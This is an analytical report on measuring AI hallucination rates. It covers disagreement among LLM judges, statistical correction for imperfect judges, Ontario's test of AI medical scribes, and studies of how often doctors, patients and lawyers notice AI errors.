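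A model can get a reference right from a search result alone, because the result shows the paper's title, authors and date. To find out what the paper says, the model has to open it, and many papers are PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. A model is also more likely to have learned a paper's title in training than the details of its experiments, because titles appear all over the web and the details may appear only in the paper.

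Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains Claude's larger improvement, which therefore may not come from more careful reading. A model can lower its measured hallucination rate by choosing sources that are easier to report accurately, though these may not be the sources a researcher wants.

### When automated judges disagree

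*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a study by Nasser that found almost no agreement among LLM judges. Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea of kappa to any number of graders and to numerical scores, was about 0.042, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Yet each judge was consistent with itself, so rerunning one of them would have made its scores look more reliable than they were.

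Their own experiment suggests how this can happen. Five language models scored 2,849 AI-written answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma gave the highest average score, 0.158, more than twice the lowest, Ministral's 0.072. Yet these two models' scores had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.53, so they ranked the answers alike to some extent, even though Gemma rated them as more harmful. Ministral had also written all the answers, which may have lowered its scores.

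Nemotron and Qwen differed in more than strictness, since their scores had a correlation of only 0.23. On informational harm, which includes factual errors and invented evidence, Nemotron's scores averaged 1.39 times the jury's mean and Qwen's 0.40 times. Qwen, a programming model, gave more weight to emotional and financial consequences. An audit that used Nemotron to count factual errors would get a very different rate from one that used Qwen.

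Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median of the five judges' scores, so that one unusual score can't decide the outcome. The median would not help if three of the five judges missed the same error.

Nasser's figure is extreme, and agreement seems to depend heavily on the task. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, compared judges from three companies on 200 samples. Its least reliable measure had an alpha of 0.42, well below the conventional minimum of 0.67 but far above Nasser's 0.042. The judges agreed about as poorly on how to rank the samples as on how to score them, so adjusting for each judge's strictness would not have fixed the problem. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, also gave different results on repeated runs, even with settings that should have made its results repeatable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tests for this inconsistency by having judges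 grade the same items three times.

### Checking a judge against people

Agreement among automated judges doesn't guarantee that they grade as people would. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human graders on three sets of material, including HealthBench answers that doctors had graded. Clarifying the rubric increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with the human graders.

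Correlation with human grades can also mislead. If a judge marks every legal essay two points too low, its marks correlate perfectly with the human examiners' marks, but it fails students who should pass. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also measures how far the judge's marks are from the human ones and how often the two agree on whether an essay passes. It measures the reliability of a single human reviewer as well, because a judge can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other.

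Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison for HalluHard, using the claims that the two students had graded. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each pair agreed:

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
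| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges did worse on content than on references, as did the models they grade. HalluHard's judge came closest to the students on content, but its lead over the OpenAI model was about four claims out of roughly 120, all from ten replies, and could easily be due to chance.

For law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. The reviewer was asked whether the judge was right, which tends to produce more agreement than grading the claims afresh. Fan and colleagues report no such checks for medical guidelines or programming.

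An agreement rate of 88% also leaves a lot of room for error in the total number of hallucinations. If 30 of 100 claims are hallucinated, a judge that agrees with experts on 88 of the claims might miss 12 hallucinations, make no other mistakes, and flag only 18. It might instead find all 30 and wrongly flag 12 other claims, for a total of 42. To work out the true rate, an auditor has to know how many mistakes of each kind the judge makes.

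### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of good answers that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged answers are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models in the same way:

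true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of a product's answers. The true rate is

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 13%

In 1,000 answers, about 133 are hallucinated, and the judge flags 113 of them. It also flags 87 of the 867 good answers. This means 87 of its 200 flags, or more than two fifths, are false alarms, even though it judges nine out of ten good answers correctly.

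Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. The judge in this example overstates any hallucination rate below 40% and understates any above it, so good and bad products look more alike than they are. If one product hallucinates in 5% of its answers and another in 10%, the judge will flag about 14% and 17.5%, making the second product's rate look only about a quarter higher when it is actually double.

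False alarms matter most when the reported rate is very low. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document that reports the model's test results. That rate is for LongFact, an older test about well-documented subjects. GPT-5 thinking had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard without web search. HalluHard's harder questions and stricter rules probably account for much of this gap. But even an excellent judge, with a specificity of 0.99, would report a rate of 1% for a model that made no errors, so a reader cannot interpret a rate that low without knowing how often the judge raises a false alarm.

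The correction adds uncertainty because the auditor has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-graded answers. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.85 came from 100 hallucinated answers and the specificity of 0.90 from 100 good ones, and the judge then graded 1,000 new answers. By Lee and colleagues' margin-of-error formula, the true rate would be between about 4% and 20%. Having the judge grade a million new answers would barely narrow that range, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 good answers used to estimate specificity. Having people grade more good answers would help much more.

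*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error becomes huge if sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero. Such a judge flags good and bad answers almost equally often, so no arithmetic can recover the true rate from its flags.

### When the judge's accuracy comes from other material

The calculation also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new answers as on the ones used to test it. It does not matter if the two sets contain different proportions of hallucinations. It matters a great deal if the errors in one set are harder to recognise, or if its good answers are easier to mistake for bad ones. Each row below starts from the same 20% of flagged answers:

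| Sensitivity on the new answers | Specificity on the new answers | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 25% |

An auditor might test a judge on famous court decisions, find a specificity of 0.90, and then use it on recent decisions that are hard to find online. If the judge flags whatever it cannot find, its specificity might fall to 0.80. All of the flagged answers would then be false alarms, but the auditor would still report a rate of 13%. In the last row, the judge was tested on invented cases, but the new answers mostly contain misread cases, and the judge misses half of those. The auditor would again report 13%, about half the true rate. The auditor could not detect either error from the flagged rate alone.

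HalluHard's judge wrongly rejected a real federal appeals court decision, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, because it could not confirm the volume and page number from the records it found online.

A judge's accuracy can differ between two products in the same test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption that it stays the same, and an auditor who applies one correction to several models relies on that assumption. The assumption may well fail in HalluHard. A judge that reads 1,500 words of a source will probably find the relevant passage more often in an encyclopedia article than in a long research paper, which would produce more false alarms for GPT-5.2 than for Claude. The auditor can avoid the assumption by having experts grade a random sample of each product's answers and estimating the judge's accuracy separately for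 each product.

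## Who operates the product during the test: Ontario's AI note-takers

In April 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 vendors to supply doctors and other health workers with AI scribes, the kind of note-taking software that companies like TORTUS sell. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had first asked clinicians to check notes from each vendor's product, and they found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20.

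Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, published these results on 12 May 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). An auditor general examines how a government runs its programmes, so this was not an expert audit like Stanford's. Spence and her staff reviewed the clinicians' comments and the scores but did not run any scribes themselves. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which Spence spoke, refers to "subsequent testing" of the scribes. Its percentages match hers, so this was probably the same test.

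### Two recordings for every vendor

Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own software without the agency watching, and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, two organisations that help run the scribe programme, judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

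| Problem in the notes | Vendors (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing from at least one of the two notes | 17 |
| Key mental health details missing from both notes | 6 |

Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. A doctor who read this later could reasonably conclude that someone had examined the patient for masses and found none.

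The Auditor General of Ontario counted notes that named the wrong drug separately from hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues' definition would cover both, because a note that names the wrong drug makes a false statement. Under that definition, at least 12 of the 20 products hallucinated, and possibly all 20, depending on how many made both kinds of error.

### What two notes per product can show

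The table counts vendors, but a doctor would want to know how many notes were wrong. Nine vendors had invented content in one or both of their notes, so it affected between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes. Six vendors missed some mental health details in both notes and 11 did in one, so exactly 23 of the 40 notes had such omissions. These figures come from two conversations, and different recordings could have produced very different results.

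Two notes per scribe are also far too few to compare the products. If all 20 scribes invented something in 26% of their notes, each would have a 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 55% chance of producing two clean notes. The clinicians would then expect to find invented content from about nine vendors and none from the other 11, which is what they found. The nine may therefore be no worse than the rest.

The results are better evidence about the market as a whole, because errors of these kinds were not confined to one or two weak products. But the 12 wrong drugs may not be independent errors. Every product processed the same recordings, so a single unclear drug name could have caused all 12.

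### The vendors ran the software

The Auditor General of Ontario warned that vendors could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes, but she did not report that any had done so. A vendor could have run a recording five times, submitted the best note and truthfully signed the statement, since that note would be unedited. It could also have used a newer model or special settings that its customers did not have.

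In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Toronto family doctors who use AI scribes and study health technology, consider the agency's reliance on unverified vendor information a more important finding than the hallucinations. They mention that journalists caught one of the approved vendors using testimonials from doctors who did not exist. A signed statement from that company would therefore be weak evidence.

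The vendors could have read the notes before submitting them. Any cheating would have made the notes look better than those customers get, so it can't explain the errors the clinicians found. Cheating would distort comparisons between vendors more, because an honest company that ran each recording once could look worse than a competitor that submitted the best of several attempts.

### How much would a second attempt help?

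Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, does the first part of a scribe's job, turning speech into text. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it twice, in April and May 2023, using default settings and the same interface that paying customers use. The recordings came from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

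One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper's transcript continued with an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. In May, it mentioned sticks dipped in egg wash instead. To find such hallucinations, the researchers picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked them by hand.

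They found 312 hallucinated transcripts, which came from 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. So 125 recordings produced a hallucination both times and 62 only once. A single run would have produced 156 hallucinated transcripts on average. Someone who could choose the better transcript of each pair would have ended up with 125, about a fifth fewer.

If hallucinations had occurred at random, only about two recordings would have produced one in both runs. Some audio evidently causes hallucinations repeatedly, and Koenecke and colleagues found that they were more common for speakers with long pauses. Their method would also miss a hallucination that was worded identically in both runs, so the number of repeat failures may be even higher. Medical notes are much longer than these transcripts, so the benefit of a second attempt may be different. But more attempts by the vendor would not fix a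 drug name that the scribe consistently gets wrong.

### Accuracy was worth 4% of the score

The vendors had little to gain from cheating on the notes, because Supply Ontario gave accuracy only 20 of the 530 available points. It gave 159 points to a vendor's presence in Ontario, including its ownership and headquarters location.

Vendors needed 371 points in total for approval, with no minimum score for accuracy. Approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 out of 20 for accuracy, so an average vendor would still have passed with 393 points if it had scored zero for accuracy.

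In June 2025 Supply Ontario told clinicians that the approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions" (*Enhancing Patient Care*, 2025). OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, called the list "a curated selection" and named documentation accuracy among the criteria, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025). Accuracy was one of the criteria, but a product could not fail on accuracy alone. Many doctors would still take these statements to mean that the products had passed an accuracy test.

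Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General of Ontario's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, but said they were a way to emphasise security and privacy, and did not mention accuracy.

### "Not actually in operational use"

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had arisen only in testing and were "not actually in operational use with doctors". Spence pointed out that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment (CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* reports both remarks). The errors did come from a test before purchase, as Crawford said, but Ontario then approved the vendors, and Crawford himself said that doctors who use AI scribes save five to seven hours a week.

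He also argued that doctors make all final decisions about treatment, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. This argument addresses harm, since a doctor who corrects a draft keeps the error out of the patient's file. The protection this offers depends on how many errors doctors catch, which Supply Ontario's test did not measure. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy. Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario has agreed only to explore whether future purchases could include such a step.

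Officials add that they have received no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 Ontario doctors who use scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. This is weak evidence of safety, because people can't report errors they don't notice.

### Were the products out of date?

In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the findings concern "2024-era scribes" and do not cover current use. He also said that newer generations are better. He is right that an old test cannot measure the error rate of current software, but he offered no newer measurements and said that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate.

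If the test is too old to count against the products, as the objection holds, it is also too old to justify approving them. The arrangement began on 27 April 2025 and runs for three years, with an option for a fourth, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. A doctor who buys a scribe near the end of that period will rely on a test of software from at least three years earlier.

Supply Ontario could answer this by testing the products again, but there is no sign that it has. Supply Ontario (2026) reopened the list in January to new vendors, excluding those it had already approved. In its replies to the auditor general, the agency promised to collect security reports from current vendors every year but did not mention new tests of their products' notes.

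Testing a new version would show whether it had improved only if the test stayed the same, as Whisper again illustrates. Koenecke and colleagues found hallucinations in about 1% of transcripts from an early version. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), reports 86.9% for the same version. The later rates are so much higher because those tests used recordings without any speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. The two later tests also used different sets of recordings.

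### The British approach

The Auditor General of Ontario contrasts the province with England. In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance telling hospitals and health workers to use only AI scribes registered with the UK's medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements that establish their products' accuracy. In Ontario, doctors may buy scribes that are not on the approved list, and a participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting noted that scribes generally fall outside Canada's medical device rules.

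The English rules are stricter, but registration is not an accuracy audit. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers generally certify their own compliance. A hospital would still need to ask who tested the notes and whether the vendor ran the software during the test.

### Tests that researchers ran themselves

Around the time Ontario was choosing its vendors, a British team tested seven commercial scribes and ran the tests itself (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*). The team recorded actors performing eight consultations, on problems such as panic attacks and memory loss. Between August 2024 and January 2025, it gave every scribe the same recordings, with default settings, and compared the 56 notes with transcripts that people had checked. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

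The percentages they report correspond to the following counts, where "severe" means an average rating of 4 or more:

| Type of error | Errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 171 | 9 |
| Statement that contradicts the recording | 17 | 3 |
| Statement with no basis in the recording | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 204 | 15 |

That is between three and four errors per note, mostly omissions. The 33 false or unsupported statements average about 0.6 per note, and at most about a quarter of the notes contained a severe error. Every product made errors. Omissions were individually less dangerous than false statements, but there were so many that they made up most of the severe errors.

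The details that the scribes most often left out included patients' worries and social circumstances. This fits Ontario's finding about mental health and makes it more credible, because the British researchers did not rely on vendors for the notes.

The number of errors varied widely by consultation, with a median of 0 for the headache and 5 for the rash. The clinician gave a clear diagnosis and treatment plan for the headache, but the rash diagnosis was uncertain and the patient needed more tests. Ontario used only two recordings, so choosing different medical complaints could have made its results much better or worse.

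Draper and colleagues warn that their error rates may be slightly too low, because real consultations include interruptions and unpredictable patients. A recording also gives every product the same audio, whereas in a clinic the audio depends on what the product's microphone picks up. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six scribes used in Canadian primary care, rated the notes good to excellent but found persistent omissions. Factors including side conversations and additional speakers affected accuracy.

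*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* describes a live test using scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A medical resident read the doctor's part and a researcher read the patient's while one of two commercial scribes took notes. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 notes. Because the words stayed the same, the researchers could see whether a product's errors changed with the speaker.

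Checking notes from real patients is the most realistic approach. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a trial in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and evaluated 356 of them for errors. The doctors used the product as customers would, and the vendor could not have known which notes they would evaluate. But the doctors were judging notes that the scribe had written for them. If they relied on memory rather than a recording, they may have missed the same details as the scribe.

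### Testing what customers get

The simplest safeguard is for auditors to open an ordinary account, as a clinic would, and run the product themselves. A vendor can refuse access, as Thomson Reuters did at first with the Stanford researchers, but a large buyer such as Supply Ontario can make access for testing a condition of the contract.

Spence recommended live demonstrations instead, and Supply Ontario said it would "consider" them. They are practical even for a large programme. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, used them to choose scribes for a national scheme that has since covered more than 11.5 million patient encounters, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. A live demonstration prevents a vendor from quietly discarding a bad note, but a vendor that operates the product can still choose the version and settings.

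Auditors should also write down the version, settings and date, and keep every recording and note. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can replace it overnight, and nobody outside the company can then repeat the test on the old version. Koenecke and colleagues published their transcripts and labels, so others can still check what Whisper produced in 2023.

Auditors need to run each recording several times and should count every run towards the result. When the vendor releases a new version, the auditors can rerun the old recordings to see what has changed. They also need some recordings that the vendor has never had, as the Stanford team did when it kept half of its dataset private. Ontario could not reuse its two recordings for this, because all 20 vendors have had copies.

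## How many errors users notice

Ontario relied on doctors to catch their AI scribes' mistakes but did not measure how many they caught. Researchers measure this by planting errors in an AI tool's output, asking people to work with it, and counting the errors that remain. This estimates the *detection probability*, the chance that a user notices an error.

### Doctors editing drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer online messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor is supposed to correct it before sending. In a 2025 study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review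 and edit.

Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The 20 doctors missed two thirds of these four errors on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five doctors dealt with the child's ketoacidosis.

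Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors, but a typical doctor noticed errors in only about 7% of the drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Their opinion was reasonable given what they had noticed, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy.

The study's main weakness is that it used only four errors. Testing 200 doctors on the same four drafts would give a more precise figure for those drafts but little information about other mistakes. The errors in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts were also mainly missing warnings, which are closer to omissions than to hallucinations. Errors may also be rarer in a real inbox. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors using a more accurate product could be less likely to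 notice each error.

### Why edits are a poor guide to detection

Recording how often doctors change a draft would give a hospital a misleading measure of how well they check it. In Biro and colleagues' study, between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits, but at least 65% missed each error. At least four doctors must therefore have edited each flawed draft and left the error in.

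Doctors edit AI drafts for many reasons besides correcting errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by revising AI drafts. Most of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. When the doctors told the model what to change instead of rewriting the text themselves, they saved effort, but new errors appeared.

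Doctors also choose whether to use a draft at all, which removes some errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used language models to count errors in drafted replies. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, about 60% below the comparison figure of 0.69. However, errors of clinical reasoning, such as failing to say when a patient should seek urgent care, made up a larger share of those that remained. Clinicians seem to discard drafts with obvious flaws and let subtler flaws through, though they may also have rejected some drafts for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

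### Bigger errors and more time

Large errors are easier to notice than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Their success depended on how far off the rating was:

| Size of the planted error | Caught by experts |
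|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Experts missed almost half of even the largest errors. But rating a teacher is partly a matter of opinion, so some experts may have thought the wrong rating was defensible.

Doctors did better in a trial where their only task was to find the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

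Doctors with sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group's accuracy on the flawed cases was

2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%

The errors lowered the doctors' accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the cases that contained them, but the doctors still got 62% of those cases right. They may have noticed fewer than 62% of the errors, because a doctor who ignored ChatGPT and worked out the diagnosis alone could have got the case right without noticing the error. The doctors also had over 12 minutes per case, which few would spend on a routine message.

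Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice on each case was likely to be. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light averaged the judgments of three other language models, so it would probably help least with errors that those models also miss.

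### What people can tell from the text alone

Patients are usually less able than doctors to tell whether a medical answer is right. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from the public that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. One person had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help.

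Four doctors sorted GPT-3's answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers, without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each was valid.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% |
| Doctors on HealthTap | 81% |

The participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and at least as large a share of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

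This result does not show that people miss 87% of medical hallucinations. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the doctors rated it "maybe" accurate or worse, so some of those answers may have contained no false statement. The doctors apparently knew that an AI had written the answers and may have rated them too harshly, since doctors in a later comparison gave AI answers lower marks when they knew the source. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and a person with a real illness might read more carefully.

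*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used questions with definite answers, so each response could be marked correct or incorrect. The questions ranged from school subjects to professional exams and included trivia. Participants saw a language model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers calculated how often a participant would give a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, and perfect judgment would score 100%.

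| Model and questions | Participants | The model's internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 59% | 78% |

The participants were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which ordinary users never see, separated the two much better, so the explanations did not convey information that the models had.

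Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers simulated a system that displayed "I am not sure" only where the model's internal probability was low. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and those who saw trivia questions were told not to look up the answers. The experiment therefore measured what readers could learn from the reply alone, and they learned very little.

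AI answers about news show a similar mismatch between accuracy and trust. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. These problems included poor sourcing and missing context, so 45% is not a hallucination rate. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. These percentages can't be directly compared, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of people. To measure how often readers notice errors, the broadcasters would have to show them the graded answers and ask which ones contained mistakes.

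### Checking against the source

Professionals can check AI text against its source, but this can take a long time. Lawyers, for example, now use AI to summarise transcripts of depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before a trial. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, worked with nine transcripts that averaged about 3,760 lines each. They give an example of a summary that valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The transcript supported the amount but did not specify life insurance. To catch the error, a lawyer would have to find the right passage and notice the missing detail.

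A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same difficulty with the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case in which the court accepted the defence under certain conditions. The answer would sound reasonable, but the defender would read the case and find no such ruling. A colleague who didn't read the case would have thought the tool worked well.

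People who check less may therefore believe that there is less to find. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students about invented case citations:

| Experience of invented citations | Students | Average checking score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Several times | 42.1% | 4.2 |
| Occasionally | 36.8% | – |
| Never | 21.1% | 2.8 |

The students who reported no invented citations also checked the least, so some of them have probably used invented citations without realising it. It may also be that students start checking citations after finding an invented one. The survey cannot separate these two explanations, and both may be true. Either way, if a student has never noticed an invented citation, that is weak evidence that the tool doesn't produce them.

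The same caution applies to surveys of doctors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* evaluated a scribe in outpatient clinics, and 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. These included drugs, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. A fifth of those who reported hallucinations called them frequent.

The 47% is a share of people, so it is a poor measure of how many notes were wrong. If 5% of notes contained a hallucination, a doctor who used the scribe for 50 notes would have a 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92% chance of getting at least one. If all the staff had used it that much, most of those who reported no hallucinations would have missed at least one. If they had used it for only five notes each, most of those who reported none would have had none to notice.

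### What reaches the public record

The *reporting probability* is the chance that a noticed error is reported somewhere it can be counted. It is probably low for most products, since fixing the mistake or asking again takes less time than complaining. App store reviews therefore probably miss many noticed errors, and they also attract people who are already annoyed. Reviewers may give one star to a reply that makes no sense and five stars to a false answer that sounds plausible.

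Courts keep better records. Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in court decisions listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill reports that the total was 2,184 in October 2026, including 1,492 cases from the United States.

This growth could come from more people using AI or from judges and lawyers becoming more suspicious. eDiscovery Today doubts the second explanation, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI. If a judge in 2023 took an invented case for an ordinary citation mistake, the decision would not mention AI, and nobody reading it later would have a reason to add it to the database. Greater suspicion would therefore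 raise the count for new decisions far more than for old ones.

The kinds of error in the database also reflect what people notice. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. In HalluHard's tests on research questions, by contrast, AI systems with web search misreported a correct reference three to seven times as often as they gave a wrong one.

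Part of that difference comes from the tools. People representing themselves account for 60% of the US cases that LawDistrict examined. Many of them probably used a general chatbot, perhaps without web search, and such a chatbot is more likely to invent a case. But we would also expect this difference if courts find most of the invented cases and few of the misread ones.

Judges and their staff can miss cases invented by AI. In October 2026, a US appeals court removed a Mississippi federal judge from a lawsuit over the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). One of the judge's orders had cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of the law, and attributed statements to people who did not exist. The judge's court explained that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have been filed.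 A state judge in Oklahoma admitted that an order he drafted with ChatGPT's help cited two nonexistent cases.

### Can doctors judge a tool for themselves?

Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, thinks doctors can learn how far to trust a tool by using it. The company says its users typically start with questions they can already answer, judge the tool by its replies, and then ask about other things. Because doctors are experts, Nadler told Palmer, "they're able to calibrate the accuracy of these systems".

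Asking a tool questions they already know the answers to is a good way for doctors to reject a bad one. A confident tone or a long explanation then matters much less than it did to the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study. A tool that was wrong a third of the time would have less than a 2% chance of getting ten questions right in a row, so almost any doctor who tried it would soon find out that it was unreliable.

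Trying a tool reveals occasional errors much less reliably than frequent ones. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions correctly, and one that is wrong 14% of the time has a 5% chance. A doctor who asked 20 questions and saw no errors could therefore rule out a terrible tool, but the tool might still be mediocre.

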